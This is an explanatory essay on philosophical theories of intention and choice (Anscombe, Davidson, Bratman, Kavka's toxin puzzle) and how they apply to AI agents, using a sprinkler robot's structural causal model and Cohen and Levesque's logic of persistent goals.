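# Intention and choice in AI agents that model their own actions

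## What do "intention" and "a causal model of one's own actions" mean?

An intention is a state that settles an agent on doing something or bringing something about. Someone who intends to visit the zoo on Thursday is no longer deciding whether to go and can work out which bus to take. Philosophers of action study intentions because they help separate what people do from what merely happens to them, and because moral and legal judgement often depends on them. Philosophers developed the theory with human beings in mind, and Pacherie (2026) notes in *Agency* that starting from human intentional action makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler kinds of agency.

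AI agents, programs that take in information about their surroundings and select actions in pursuit of a goal, raise new difficulties for the theory. Such an agent can use a causal model, a representation of what causes what, to work out what would follow from each action it might take. Some agents can also represent what they themselves are about to do. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether either ability gives an agent intentions, what an intention would add to its choices, and whether forming an intention and then choosing accordingly amounts to free will. A choice here is the selection of one option from several that the agent treats as open. Much of the disagreement depends on what these terms mean.

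### Three uses of "intention"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) illustrates three uses of the word with the writing of the entry itself. Typing the words is an intentional action. The writer types them with the further intention of writing an introductory sentence. This is the intention with which he acts, meaning the outcome he is typing to achieve. He also intends to complete the entry by the end of the month, which is an intention for the future that he can keep while he is asleep or cooking dinner.

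One of these three uses of "intention" can apply without the others. A reviewer who intends to write about a book but has yet to open it has an intention for the future but has not yet acted on it. A person who idly waves an arm acts intentionally but may have no further purpose. The British philosopher Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), distinguished the same three uses and thought it implausible that the word changes its meaning from one to the next, so philosophers have looked for what unites them. Most now treat an intention as a mental state and explain the other uses through it, while a minority who follow Anscombe start from action.

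This distinction matters for machines. A chess program that gives up a knight to open a line of attack looks like a candidate for acting with an intention. But if it searches the position afresh before every move, it may carry nothing over from one move to the next. That makes it a much poorer candidate for having an intention about the future, which normally involves some commitment to a plan.

Intention is also easily confused with intentionality, which is the property of being about something. A belief that the grass is wet is about the grass, and so is a wish that it were dry. Both have intentionality, but neither is an intention, because neither settles anyone on doing anything. Intentions have intentionality too, because they are about something the agent is to do or bring about. The adjective "intentional" is used for both concepts, so "an intentional state" may mean any state that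 is about something, whereas "an intentional action" means something done on purpose. The dispute over whether a machine's states are about anything in their own right, or only through the people who make and use it, is primarily about intentionality and secondarily about intention.

### Reasons as causes, and the question "Why?"

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the best-known account of what connects an intention to an action in his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons and Causes". In his terms, a person has a "primary reason" for an action when she favours actions of a certain kind and believes that this action is of that kind. For example, she wants light, believes that flipping the switch will produce it, and flips the switch. If the light also alerts a burglar, she has alerted him unintentionally, because she had no desire to do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's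 entry *Donald Davidson*, he then argued that reasons explain actions just insofar as they cause them.

Davidson's main argument is about people who have more reasons for an action than they act on. Suppose a woman wants to cool the room, would also like to hear the busker outside, and believes that opening the window will do both. She may still open it only because she is hot. Both reasons fit the action equally well, so fit cannot make one of them *the* reason she acted. Davidson answers that only one of them caused her to act. Many of his contemporaries had thought that reasons could not cause anything, and *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives him most of the credit for overturning that consensus. He later saw that his theory left out the reviewer with the unopened book, and he came to accept intending as a state in its own right.

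For Anscombe, an action is intentional if "a certain sense of the question 'Why?'" applies to it, the sense in which an answer gives a reason for acting. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls this approach strikingly social because it starts from a question one person might ask another. If the answer is "I did not know I was doing that", the question does not apply and the action was not intentional. The question still applies when the answer is "For no particular reason", so an idle wave counts as intentional.

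Her main example is a man moving his arm up and down at a pump. If we ask why he is moving his arm, the answer is that he is pumping water. If we keep asking why, we learn that he is pumping to replenish the house's water supply, and replenishing it to poison the people inside. Each answer redescribes the same action and gives an intention in it, and the last gives the intention of the whole. An action is therefore intentional only under some descriptions. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* gives the example of Oedipus, who with a single blow strikes a man intentionally and his father unintentionally.

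Now suppose the man knows about the poison and says that he did not care and was only doing his job of pumping. For Anscombe, that answer falls outside the range that makes an action intentional, although she immediately asks whether a man can fix his intentions just by saying what they are. The Stanford entry on intention concludes instead that the man poisons the household intentionally, even though he does not intend to. The poisoning is now a side effect, a foreseen result that is neither the agent's end nor a means to it. Ordinary usage does not clearly settle whether side effects count as intentional, so anyone who wants a formal definition of intention has to decide.

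Anscombe also denies that an intention causes the action. Richter explains in *Intention in G.E.M. Anscombe (1919–2001)* that, on her view, an intention is an aspect of the act and not an earlier event that brings it about. This changes what an investigator should look for in a machine. On Davidson's view, the investigator needs to find an internal state that produced the behaviour, and a language model's fluent answer to "Why did you do that?" could be false if something else produced the behaviour. On Anscombe's view, the investigator asks whether that question applies to the behaviour at all, and searching for an internal cause may be misguided.

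Anscombe remarks that someone who does one thing to bring about another cannot calmly accept that the first will not lead to the second. If the man at the pump agreed that pumping would never fill the tank, he could not be pumping in order to fill it. Acting for the sake of an outcome therefore involves some view of what causes what, and a structural causal model is a precise way to write that view down.

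### A robot, a sprinkler and wet grass

A structural causal model is a set of variables together with equations that give each variable's value from the values of its direct causes. Take a garden robot that controls a sprinkler. Let R be 1 if it rained overnight and 0 if it did not, let S be 1 if the sprinkler runs in the morning, and let W be 1 if the grass is then wet. The causes of rain lie outside the model, which simply gives rain a probability of 0.3. The other two variables have equations:

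S = 1 − R

W = max(R, S)

The robot runs the sprinkler if and only if the night was dry, and either rain or the sprinkler makes the grass wet. A diagram would have arrows from rain (R) to the sprinkler (S), and from both to wet grass (W).

In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie distinguish three levels of question about such a system, which they call seeing, doing and imagining. At the level of seeing, a neighbour who finds the sprinkler off can conclude that it rained and that the grass is wet, because the robot leaves the sprinkler off only after rain.

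Suppose instead that she climbs over and holds the switch in the off position herself. This is an intervention: it sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. In the model, one deletes the equation for S, writes S = 0 in its place, erases the arrow from R to S and leaves everything else alone. Rain still has a probability of 0.3, and now only rain can wet the grass. In the usual notation,

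P(W = 1 | S = 0) = 1, but P(W = 1 | do(S = 0)) = 0.3.

The sprinkler is off in both cases, but the answers differ because the switch carries information about the weather only if the robot left it off, not if the neighbour forced it off. An intervention does not have to involve a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* defines it as a suitable causal process from outside the system, so a power cut could also be an intervention.

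Imagining means asking a counterfactual question about what would have happened if something had been different. One morning the sprinkler is running and the grass is wet. Would the grass have been wet if the robot had left the sprinkler off? We first infer from the running sprinkler that the night was dry, so R = 0. We then set S to 0 by intervention and recompute the grass with R still at 0. This gives W = max(0, 0) = 0, so the grass would have been dry. The figure of 0.3 no longer applies because we already know that it didn't rain.

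In an example from Pearl and Mackenzie, two soldiers fire at a prisoner on a captain's signal, and either shot is enough to kill. If one soldier had decided not to shoot, the prisoner would have died anyway. So the fact that an outcome would have happened without an agent's action does not show that the agent played no part in it, much less that the agent did not intend it.

So far, the equation for S has described the robot's behaviour from outside, as fixed. To treat S as a decision, we remove that equation and let the agent choose the value. We also record its options (on or off) and what it observes before choosing (here, R). A utility variable then scores the result. Let U = 10W − 2S, so that wet grass adds 10 and using water subtracts 2. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action for each situation it may observe, and this robot has four possible policies.

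| Policy | Probability of wet grass | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | 1 | 8.0 |
| Always off | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| On only after a dry night | 1 | 8.6 |
| On only after rain | 0.3 | 2.4 |

The best policy is the rule S = 1 − R from the start of the example, but the rule now has a rationale because it follows from the utility and from how the grass gets wet.

The garden example comes from MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who study agency through causal models and call their gardener Mr Jones. They require that an agent be able to act in more than one way, but its decision may still have causes and be predictable. They care most that the consequences of the behaviour drive it. Mr Jones waters the grass because that makes it green, and he would probably stop if it needed no water.

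A researcher could test this on the robot by cutting the pipe, so that W = R whatever the sprinkler does. "Always off" still earns 3.0, and every other policy now earns less. A robot that can find out about the cut and revise its policy will keep the sprinkler off, while a simple timer will keep switching it on. MacDermott and colleagues represent this sensitivity with a second layer of variables, each describing how one ordinary variable responds to its causes. In this layer, an arrow from the grass's variable to the robot's means that a change in how the grass responds can change the robot's policy. The robot can adapt only if the pipe is cut before its policy is fixed. Given the right experiments, a researcher can use such patterns of adaptation to work out which variable in an unfamiliar system is a decision and which is the utility it serves.

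### The intentional stance

MacDermott and colleagues are careful to write that agents act *as if* they had preferences. This recalls what the American philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, a method of explaining a system by the beliefs and goals it would be rational for it to have, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett contrasted this with predicting behaviour from a system's physics or its design. Someone playing against a chess computer has no time to trace its circuits or read its code, and does much better by assuming that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen. "Intentional" here refers to intentionality, the property of being about something, so the stance covers beliefs and desires as well as intentions. Dennett held that a system whose behaviour can be reliably and richly predicted in this way really does have beliefs, and that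 no further inner fact is required. Many of his critics think one is. Anyone who accepts Davidson's view of reasons has cause to agree with these critics about intentions, because good predictions alone do not show which internal state, if any, produced the behaviour.

### Two models an agent can have of its own actions

"A causal model of its own actions" can mean a model of what the actions would cause. The robot has this if it represents that running the sprinkler wets the grass and uses up water, which is all it needs to compare its options. The phrase can also mean a model of what causes the actions. The robot then represents another variable, its own intention I, with S = I, and represents I as depending on the weather, the value of wet grass and perhaps its battery charge. This second representation is a self-model. Even an accurate diagram of the robot drawn by a researcher is not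 a self-model, because the robot's preference for wet grass can drive its policy without the robot representing that preference anywhere.

The robot can have the first model without the second. A chess program usually does, since it evaluates moves but has no variable for what it intends. Having both models creates a tension, because the robot treats S as open when it compares options but as determined by its intention, I, when it predicts its own behaviour. To work out the effects of do(S = 1), it erases every arrow into S, and those are the arrows that the self-model adds.

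A self-model might also be only a forecast. Anscombe imagines a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the list is wrong, but if the shopper's own list doesn't match, the mistake is in what he bought. If a robot has learned from its logs that it tends to water at six, its representation of watering at six is like the detective's list. To be like the shopper's list, the representation would have to help cause the watering, and a missed watering would have to be something for the robot to correct.

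Whether such an agent has intentions may therefore depend on which kind of model it has. A model of consequences is mostly relevant to the intention with which an agent acts, because it contains the outcomes the agent could be acting to bring about. A self-model is more relevant to intentions for the future and to the agent's ability to say what it is doing without having to look, which Anscombe thought characteristic of intentional action.

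## Is intending something the same as choosing it?

The garden robot chooses a policy by comparing what would follow from each option. Whether it also intends to water the grass depends on what an intention is. If an intention is only a combination of beliefs and preferences, or a verdict that one option is best, the robot may have one once it finishes comparing. If an intention is a further state beyond these, the robot could keep choosing well without ever having one.

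### Beliefs, desires and verdicts

On the simplest account, intending to do something is wanting to do it and believing that you will. This account requires only desire and belief, which everyone already accepts as mental states. It also explains an observation by the British philosopher Paul Grice, that it sounds odd to say you intend to go to a concert but may not go. If intending to go includes believing that you will, then adding that you may not go takes back part of what you said.

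But the belief and the desire can be present without the intention. A man who has just heard an insult may want to answer back and, knowing himself, expect that he will, while still trying to make up his mind. The intention can also be present without the belief. In *Two Faces of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1984) describes planning to stop at a bookshop on the way home while knowing that he becomes absent-minded on his bicycle and may well ride past. He plans to stop without believing either that he will or that he won't.

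Sinhababu (2013), among others, has recently defended the reduction. In *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, he argues that pairs of desires and beliefs can explain what Bratman and others thought they could not. In such accounts the belief is about means and is not a prediction, so the forgetful cyclist is not a counterexample. The insulted man is harder to explain, because while he deliberates he wants to speak and also wants to keep quiet, and he has a suitable belief about the means to each. A reductionist could say that he intends whatever he wants most, but then his intention would change whenever his temper changed.

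Davidson instead identified intending with an "all-out" judgement that the action is desirable, once he had accepted that people can intend things they have not begun to do. A smoker can judge a cigarette desirable in one respect and undesirable in another, but an all-out judgement has no such qualification. Davidson added that nobody can intend what they believe to be impossible. Hossein Khani, in *Davidson on Pure Intending*, reads Davidson as still treating intention as an irreducible state, so the later view may not reduce intention to other states as the belief-desire account does.

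People who act against their better judgement are a problem for this view. A smoker may conclude that he ought to quit, yet decide to carry on. Davidson replied that the smoker's conclusion is only conditional, a judgement that quitting is better given everything he has considered. His all-out, or unconditional, judgement is his intention, and it favours smoking. The Stanford entry on intention reports that this reply has convinced few people, because it seems possible to judge unconditionally that quitting is better and still smoke.

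### Choosing without a reason for either option

In an old story, a donkey starves between two identical bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Philosophers call such situations Buridan cases, after the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan. Bratman (1985), in *Davidson's Theory of Intention*, used one to argue against the view that an intention is an all-out judgement. Suppose someone can stop at either of two bookshops tomorrow, knows that he can't visit both, and finds them equally attractive. If an all-out judgement ranks its object above every alternative, he can't make one about either shop, so he can't intend to visit either. If it only ranks its object at least as high as every alternative, he makes one about both shops, so he intends to visit both while knowing that he can't. In practice, people pick a shop and then intend to go to that one and not the other.

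Eugene Chislenko has argued that no one can decide between options they see as equally good. A person can drift, without intending to, until one option stands out. Drifting might save the donkey stuck between two identical bales of hay, since sooner or later it will be slightly nearer one of them. It won't help someone choosing between a career in law and one in music if the two are too different to count as equally good and neither is better, because a slightly higher salary in law would not settle the choice.

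A program that scores every option with a single number never has the lawyer's problem, since any two numbers are either equal or ranked. Two options can still tie exactly, and a random draw will break the tie, but the program has to keep the result. If it drew again at every step, it could keep turning back and forth between two shops for as long as their scores stayed level.

*Future intentions, plans, and the problem of Buridan's Ass* objects that plans, which Bratman puts in place of Davidson's judgement, don't solve the problem either, because no theory of practical reasoning determines which option the agent should take. This seems right about the moment of picking, but a plan does explain why the pick is worth making and why the agent doesn't reopen the question later.

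### Intentions as parts of plans

Bratman argued instead, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), that intentions are elements of plans, and that these plans are partial, meaning people settle on something and fill in the details as the time approaches. Suppose a woman decides on Monday to fly to Lisbon on Friday. Her intention settles the matter, so she stops comparing Lisbon with Porto. It also filters her other options, so she rules out an invitation to dinner at home on Friday without weighing its merits. Finally, she now has to work out how to get to the airport, which leads her to form further intentions about means.

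Intentions have to be consistent with one another in a way that desires don't. Bratman could rationally want to play basketball today and also want to finish his paper today, while knowing that he didn't have time for both, but it would be irrational for him to *intend* to do both. That would violate what he calls strong consistency, which requires that a person could carry out all their intentions together if all their beliefs were true.

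Standard decision theory has no obvious place for intentions. Its agents choose what they believe to be the best means to their ends, whereas people also make plans in advance and let those plans guide them later (van Hees and Roy 2007). Bratman argues that planning is useful because it lets people decide while they have time to think, pursue projects that take months, and coordinate with one another. An agent that could recompute everything instantly and had nobody to coordinate with would have much less use for intentions. The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque later expressed the persistence of intentions in a formal logic.

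Bratman denies that an intention is just one more reason for the action. If it were, someone could make a foolish option reasonable by deciding on it. Treating an intention as a reason would also make its requirements too weak. If a traveller intends to make a trip and learns that only a taxi will get her to the airport, she has to take the taxi or give up the trip. If her intention were only one consideration among many, she would be free to do neither.

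The practical argument has a weakness because a habit can help in the long run and still do harm today. If the benefits of sticking to plans give the traveller a reason to stick to this one, intentions supply reasons after all. If they don't, she has good reason to keep up a habit of reasoning badly. Bratman later replied that it is irrational to combine intending an end, believing that some means is necessary, and not intending the means. She can avoid the irrationality by dropping the end. Joseph Raz, Niko Kolodny and others think that there are no separate rules of this kind, only reasons for acting one way or another.

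### Trying to hit two targets

Even if intentions are parts of plans, people might still intend whatever they do intentionally. Bratman calls this the Simple View and argues against it using an example about a video game.

He begins with a single game in which he guides a missile towards a target. The game is hard and he doubts that he will succeed, but he is skilled and hits the target in the way he was trying to. He hits it intentionally, and so far we can also say that he intended to hit it. He then plays two such games at once, one with each hand. He hits target 1 but misses target 2. He was trying equally hard at both, so if he intended to hit target 1, he also intended to hit target 2.

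Now he learns that the games are linked. There is a reward for hitting either target, but if he is about to hit both at the same moment, the machines shut down. He decides to keep playing both, which can be sensible. Suppose that, without the shutdown rule, each missile would hit with probability 0.3, independently of the other. Playing one game wins the reward with probability 0.3, while playing both wins it with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, even though the machines shut down with probability 0.09. Playing both is better whenever each missile's chance of hitting is below one half.

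Suppose he hits target 1, again through skill, and so hits it intentionally. On the Simple View, he must have intended to hit it and, by symmetry, intended to hit target 2 as well. But he knows that he can't hit both, so these intentions would break strong consistency and make him irrational, which he isn't. Bratman concludes that he had neither intention, and that the Simple View is false.

A defender of the Simple View might say that strong consistency applies only to intentions for the future. Bratman answers that the player may have planned the games that morning as part of his day, and that those intentions are still part of the plan when he acts on them. Someone else might say that the reward gives the player a good reason to be inconsistent. But to win it he only needs to try for each target, and he can consistently intend to try for each. Perhaps, then, all he does intentionally is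 hit one target or the other. That would fairly describe a single shot fired towards a pair of targets, but here each target separately guides one of his hands, and he stops trying for target 1 because he sees that he has hit it.

Bratman's conclusion has more worrying consequences. He has to say that the player "endeavours" to hit target 1 without intending to, and Hugh McCann objected that this introduces extra states that look very much like intentions. One could instead keep the Simple View and treat consistency as a demand that good reasons can outweigh.

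Andrew Peet's *Contrastive Intentions* explains that the Simple View is tempting because it seems to follow from two widely accepted claims, that what we do intentionally is what we choose to do and that choosing to do something involves forming an intention to do it. If Bratman is right, at least one of these claims is false. Either the player hit target 1 intentionally without choosing to hit it, or he chose to hit it without intending to.

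### The package deal

Side effects further challenge the link between choosing and intending. Bratman's best-known example concerns two pilots, and *Information Philosopher's Double Effect* traces it to earlier cases from Anscombe and Jonathan Bennett. Both pilots want to help win a war. Terror Bomber plans to frighten the enemy into surrender by bombing a school and killing the children inside. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that the bombs will also kill the children in the school next door. He has considered this and concluded that destroying the plant is worth it.

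Both pilots expect the children to die, but only Terror Bomber needs them to. If we apply Bratman's three jobs, we can see how differently the two would think and act. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, such as by finding out when the school is full. If he considers a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate the school, he has to rule it out because it conflicts with his plan. If the children move, he will change his target. Strategic Bomber doesn't have to work out how to kill them and has no reason to avoid the troop movement, and an evacuation would leave his plan intact. For him the deaths are a side effect. The traditional doctrine of double effect sometimes permits people to cause a harm as a side effect when they may not cause it as an end or a means.

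Intended effects aren't always easy to distinguish from side effects. Bennett pointed out that Terror Bomber strictly needs the children only to *seem* dead until the war is over. If that makes their deaths a side effect, the distinction is of little use. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and it arises for any definition that counts as intended only what the plan strictly requires.

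The package deal is a separate problem. Strategic Bomber took the deaths into account when he deliberated, so he seems to have chosen a whole scenario in which the plant is destroyed and the children die. People intend what they choose, so he intends to kill the children, which the comparison with Terror Bomber seemed to rule out.

Gilbert Harman avoids this conclusion by denying that Strategic Bomber chose the whole scenario. He argues that a decision should include only an end and the means to it. The agent can believe that the side effects will happen without including them in the decision, which saves mental effort. Stewart Goetz also excludes unwelcome side effects, because he thinks a decision includes only the features that the agent counts in the option's favour.

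Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, replies with the case of a father who can't both attend a job interview and collect his child from school. He decides to go to the interview, but he can't face deciding to leave the child, so he treats that as something he merely predicts. He hasn't settled what to do. His unwillingness to leave the child held him back while he deliberated, and believing that he will do it doesn't make him willing. This is a good reason to think an honest choice includes the known downsides.

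Bratman gives up the other premise. He agrees that the choice covers the whole scenario, but denies that people intend everything they choose. Strategic Bomber may have a standing policy against killing children, and that policy keeps him from intending their deaths. Rozeboom objects that this makes too much depend on the policy. A pilot without one would apparently intend the deaths, even if he planned and flew in exactly the same way.

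In Rozeboom's own solution, the intention forms earlier, during deliberation. He argues that to consider an option seriously, an agent must already link it to an end, which she does by forming a conditional intention to do A in order to achieve E, provided that she decides to do A. The intention takes effect when she decides. It concerns the action and its end, while the decision also covers the action's drawbacks. Peet doubts this solution because it requires denying that intentions are the conclusions of practical reasoning.

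Peet prefers to change the structure of intention, so that a person intends one thing *rather than* another. In his variant of Anscombe's example of the man at the pump, the man takes money to fill a house with poisonous gas, discovers that a family is inside, and carries on. He intends to kill the family rather than stop pumping, but he does not intend to kill them rather than let them live, because he would spare them if he could still fill the house with gas. This preserves the link between choosing and intending, but the question of whether he intended the deaths no longer has a yes-or-no answer, which is a serious drawback for a court or anyone auditing a machine.

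### A million dollars for an intention

In the bomber's case the choice covers more than the intention does. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes someone who has a strong reason to form an intention but finds that she can't just choose to have it. A billionaire shows her a toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check whether she has the intention. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which would reach her account hours before she was due to drink it.

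The money is harder to earn than it seems, because by the afternoon you will either have the million or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You can foresee this at midnight. If you plan to form the intention and drop it in the morning, you don't intend to drink. At most, you intend to form that intention. The contract also excludes every trick that would help, such as hiring a hypnotist, arranging to forget the facts, or signing away your fortune if you don't drink.

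Kavka takes intentions to be dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting. He concludes that they are not inner commands or acts of will, because you could perform one of those at midnight and collect the money. The million is a reason to *intend* to drink but not a reason to drink. So intentions are only partly voluntary, much as beliefs are. You can't come to believe that it is raining because someone offers to pay you to.

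*So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* traces the difficulty to what you believe at midnight. On this account, a person cannot intend to do something later if she believes that, when the time comes, she will have no motivating reason that could explain her doing it. This also fits ordinary cases of intending something unpleasant. Someone can intend to go to the dentist because she expects that she will still want healthy teeth at the time of the appointment.

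David Gauthier and Edward McClennen have defended a more optimistic answer. A person who reliably carries out plans that benefit her overall would pass the scan, drink the toxin and end up sick with the million, which is better than being healthy without it. If it is rational to adopt the plan, they argue, it can be rational to follow it through. The main difficulty for this view is that by the afternoon the money is already in the bank, and the only thing left to decide is whether to be ill. In *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (1996), Alfred Mele criticises both versions of the view and questions the lessons that Kavka drew. He had argued in an earlier paper, *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* (1992), that the puzzle is about intending itself and the nature of intentional action, as well as which intentions are rational.

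### Deciding as an act, and choosing without judging

The toxin puzzle is consistent with people sometimes forming intentions by deciding. Mele holds that deciding to do something is a momentary mental act of forming an intention to do it, which resolves the agent's uncertainty about what to do. Rozeboom lists Harry Frankfurt, Pamela Hieronymi and Richard Holton among others who accept that decisions are acts of this kind. On this view, the person at midnight can't decide to drink the toxin for the same reason she can't intend to, because deciding would be forming the intention.

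On Mele's account, every decision produces an intention, but people can also intend to do something without having decided to do it. When he unlocks his office door in the morning, he intends to unlock it, but he does it from habit and there is nothing to decide. Anyone who accepts this account has to solve the package deal differently from Bratman, because deciding on the children's deaths would be forming an intention to bring them about.

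Holton, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), treats choice as an act that forms an intention and separates it from the judgement that an option is best. People can choose without making that judgement, as in Buridan cases, or choose against it, as a smoker might. He therefore distinguishes acting against one's judgement from failing to stick to one's intentions. The judgement can also come after the choice. Rozeboom, citing Holton, allows that deciding sometimes helps people see the merits of their options more clearly, but suspects they are often only rationalising.

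The garden robot has no such gap. Once it has scored its policies, it has nothing left to choose except how to break a tie. If Holton is right, what we call the robot's choice is closer to a judgement that it acts on automatically. Someone who holds that intending is an all-out judgement could reply that this makes the robot an unusually clear case of intending.

### Which comes first?

According to Mele and Holton, the choice comes first and forms the intention. The choice is soon over, but the intention can last for months. The traveller who chose Lisbon on Monday still intends, on Thursday, to go there. This account fits most deliberate planning and explains how someone can pick a bookshop for no reason and then have a settled plan. It leaves out intentions that people acquire by habit.

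The intention can also come first and guide a later choice. Because the traveller intends to be in Lisbon on Friday, she chooses between a morning flight and an evening one and never considers the dinner at home. Bratman's theory is mainly about this order, and people also have it in mind when they ask whether forming an intention and then choosing accordingly is free will. The later choice is usually about means, but the traveller could still cancel. The toxin puzzle depends on the person knowing at midnight that she will have that same freedom in the afternoon.

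An intention can follow one choice and precede another. For example, choosing a flight forms a new intention that guides the choice of a taxi. A chess program that starts a new search before every move doesn't link its choices in this way.

Some philosophers think that intending and choosing can be a single event. A woman who sees a friend across the street and waves back doesn't first choose, then intend, then wave. Davidson thought that, at least for brief actions, we can identify the action itself with the all-out judgement. Michael Thompson and others who follow Anscombe go further and treat every intention as an action already in progress, so that someone who intends to visit the zoo on Thursday is already in the process of going there, however little she has done. *Disjunctivism about Intending* makes a related proposal that acting with an intention is either doing the thing intentionally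 or failing at it in a certain way, and that the two share no common inner state. Brozzo (2021), in *Against the Distinction Between Intentions for the Future and Intentions for the Present*, also argues against dividing intentions by whether they concern the present or the future.

The single-event view is convincing for the wave but much less so when there is a long wait before the action. Someone who intends to blink at three o'clock tomorrow has nothing to prepare or do until then. She is clearly in a state of intending to blink, but it is hard to say what action she is already performing.

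## Can a program hold an intention as a commitment?

Bratman's idea that intentions commit people to partial plans appealed to computer scientists, who had to decide how firmly a robot should stick to its plan. A robot that never reconsiders will keep pursuing a hopeless plan, while one that reconsiders after every step may never finish anything. In "Intention Is Choice with Commitment" (1990), Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque made the best-known attempt to use formal logic to define a sensible middle course. They defined intention in terms of belief, choice, action and time rather than treating it as a basic concept.

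### The persistent goal

In their logic, a possible world is one complete course of events. (BEL x p) means that p is true in every world that agent x considers possible. From those worlds the agent selects the ones it wants, and (GOAL x p) means that p is true in all the worlds it has selected. A goal in this sense is close to a choice. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, sets out their definition of a persistent goal, written (P-GOAL x p), which combines three conditions:

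1. (BEL x ¬p)
2. (GOAL x (LATER p))
3. [BEFORE ((BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p)) ¬(GOAL x (LATER p))]

The symbols ¬ and ∨ mean "not" and "or", and □ means "always". LATER p means that p is false now but will become true, and BEFORE means that its first condition comes true before its second, if the second ever does. Suppose p means that the traveller is in Lisbon. She believes that she isn't there yet, and she has chosen to be there later. She won't give up this choice until she believes that she has arrived or that she never will.

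An intention is a special kind of persistent goal. For an action a, the definition is:

(INTEND1 x a) = (P-GOAL x [DONE x (BEL x (HAPPENS a))?; a])

HAPPENS means that the action comes next, and DONE means that the agent has just done it. The question mark tests whether a condition holds, and the semicolon means "and then". So *x* is committed to having done *a* immediately after believing that it was about to do *a*. Requiring this belief excludes accidents. Someone who intends to delete a file but deletes it by accidentally sitting on the keyboard hasn't carried out her intention.

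Agents also intend outcomes without having settled how to bring them about. For an outcome p, Cohen and Levesque use a longer formula, in which ∃ means "there is some", ∧ means "and", and e and e′ are sequences of actions. Two of its conditions are abbreviated here as B and C:

(INTEND2 x p) = (P-GOAL x ∃e (DONE x [B ∧ C]?; e; p?))

The agent x is committed to having done some sequence e that ended with p. Condition B, (BEL x ∃e′ (HAPPENS x e′; p?)), means that just before starting, x believed that some sequence would lead to p. Condition C, ¬(GOAL x ¬(HAPPENS x e; p?)), means that x had not ruled out e as that sequence. Condition C deals with a story from the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A man sets off to kill his uncle, becomes so agitated that he loses control of his car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He believed that he would bring about his uncle's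 death, but none of the futures he had chosen included the crash, so he hasn't done what he intended.

### Choosing the pain without intending it

Suppose a patient believes that having a tooth filled always hurts. She feels pain in every world she considers possible where the dentist fills her tooth, so in selecting among those worlds she also chooses the pain. This matches Bratman's answer to the package deal, that a person chooses a whole scenario without intending everything in it.

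A patient who chooses to have a tooth filled, believing that it will hurt, need not be committed to the pain. If the dentist mentions a new anaesthetic, she can stop believing that the filling will hurt and immediately drop the pain from what she has chosen. If the pain were a persistent goal, she could drop it only after coming to believe that she had suffered it or never would. She therefore has no persistent goal of being in pain and does not intend it.

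This solution depends on her being able to change her mind. Suppose she is not in pain yet, never doubts that fillings hurt, and does get the tooth filled. Then she keeps choosing a future with pain in it until she believes the pain has arrived, so her choice meets the definition of a persistent goal. Creel notes that Cohen and Levesque admitted their treatment of side effects was imperfect.

### Singh's counterexamples

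The computer scientist Munindar Singh raised more damaging problems. Cohen and Levesque assume that an agent eventually drops every goal, and they define a persistent goal as one the agent drops only after coming to believe that it has been achieved or never will be. Singh imagines having the persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, is on top of Mount Everest. Suppose he does not come to believe that Kohl will never be there, and is never wrong when he believes that Kohl is there. Then he will at some point believe that Kohl is on Everest, and Kohl will be there, even if neither man does anything to bring this about.

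The definition also makes it hard to intend the same thing twice in a row, because a persistent goal must be something the agent believes is not yet true. If the garden robot has just run the sprinkler for a minute, "I have just run the sprinkler for a minute" is already true, so the robot can't intend to run it for another minute.

In Singh's third case, a cafeteria worker has one order for tea and another for coffee, and he picks up a cup before deciding which drink to pour. The definition requires him to have believed, before he started, that he was about to carry out a whole sequence, such as picking up the cup, pouring tea and taking it to the table. He had no such belief about either drink, so whichever he serves, he hasn't served it in the way his intention required.

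Creel replies that the worker could still hope to satisfy the definition on a later attempt, but he agrees that the theory needs a weaker kind of intention. He defines a weak intention as a commitment to bringing something about oneself. A strong intention adds the belief that a particular plan will now achieve it. The worker has weak intentions to serve both drinks and forms a strong one when he reaches for the teapot. Creel also ties each intended action to a result, so the aim of a second minute of watering can be wetter soil than the first minute produced. He acknowledges that the weak version has a drawback, because the man who ran over his uncle now counts as having fulfilled his weak intention by accident.

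These objections concern details of the definitions, and most of those details can be repaired. The objections don't undermine the idea of a goal that an agent keeps until it believes the goal is achieved or impossible, and engineers have used that idea in industrial robotics and in software for teams of agents. In *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, Singh argues more broadly that a theory of commitment should explain how commitment is rational for agents with limited resources. The definition of a persistent goal specifies when an agent may give up, but not how much effort it should spend checking whether those conditions hold.

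Whether the traveller has a persistent goal on Monday depends partly on what she will go on choosing until Friday. Creel points out that an agent need not be aware of this part of the definition, so it can be mistaken about its own commitments. On this account, an intention is a pattern in an agent's beliefs and choices over time, so a programmer could not find it by inspecting the agent's memory on Monday.

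### Intention as a state of its own

The lecture slides *Intentionality* describe Cohen and Levesque's approach as reducing intention to choice, and list it beside the main alternative, by Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) gives intention its own symbol, with the same standing as belief and goal. "BDI" stands for belief, desire and intention.

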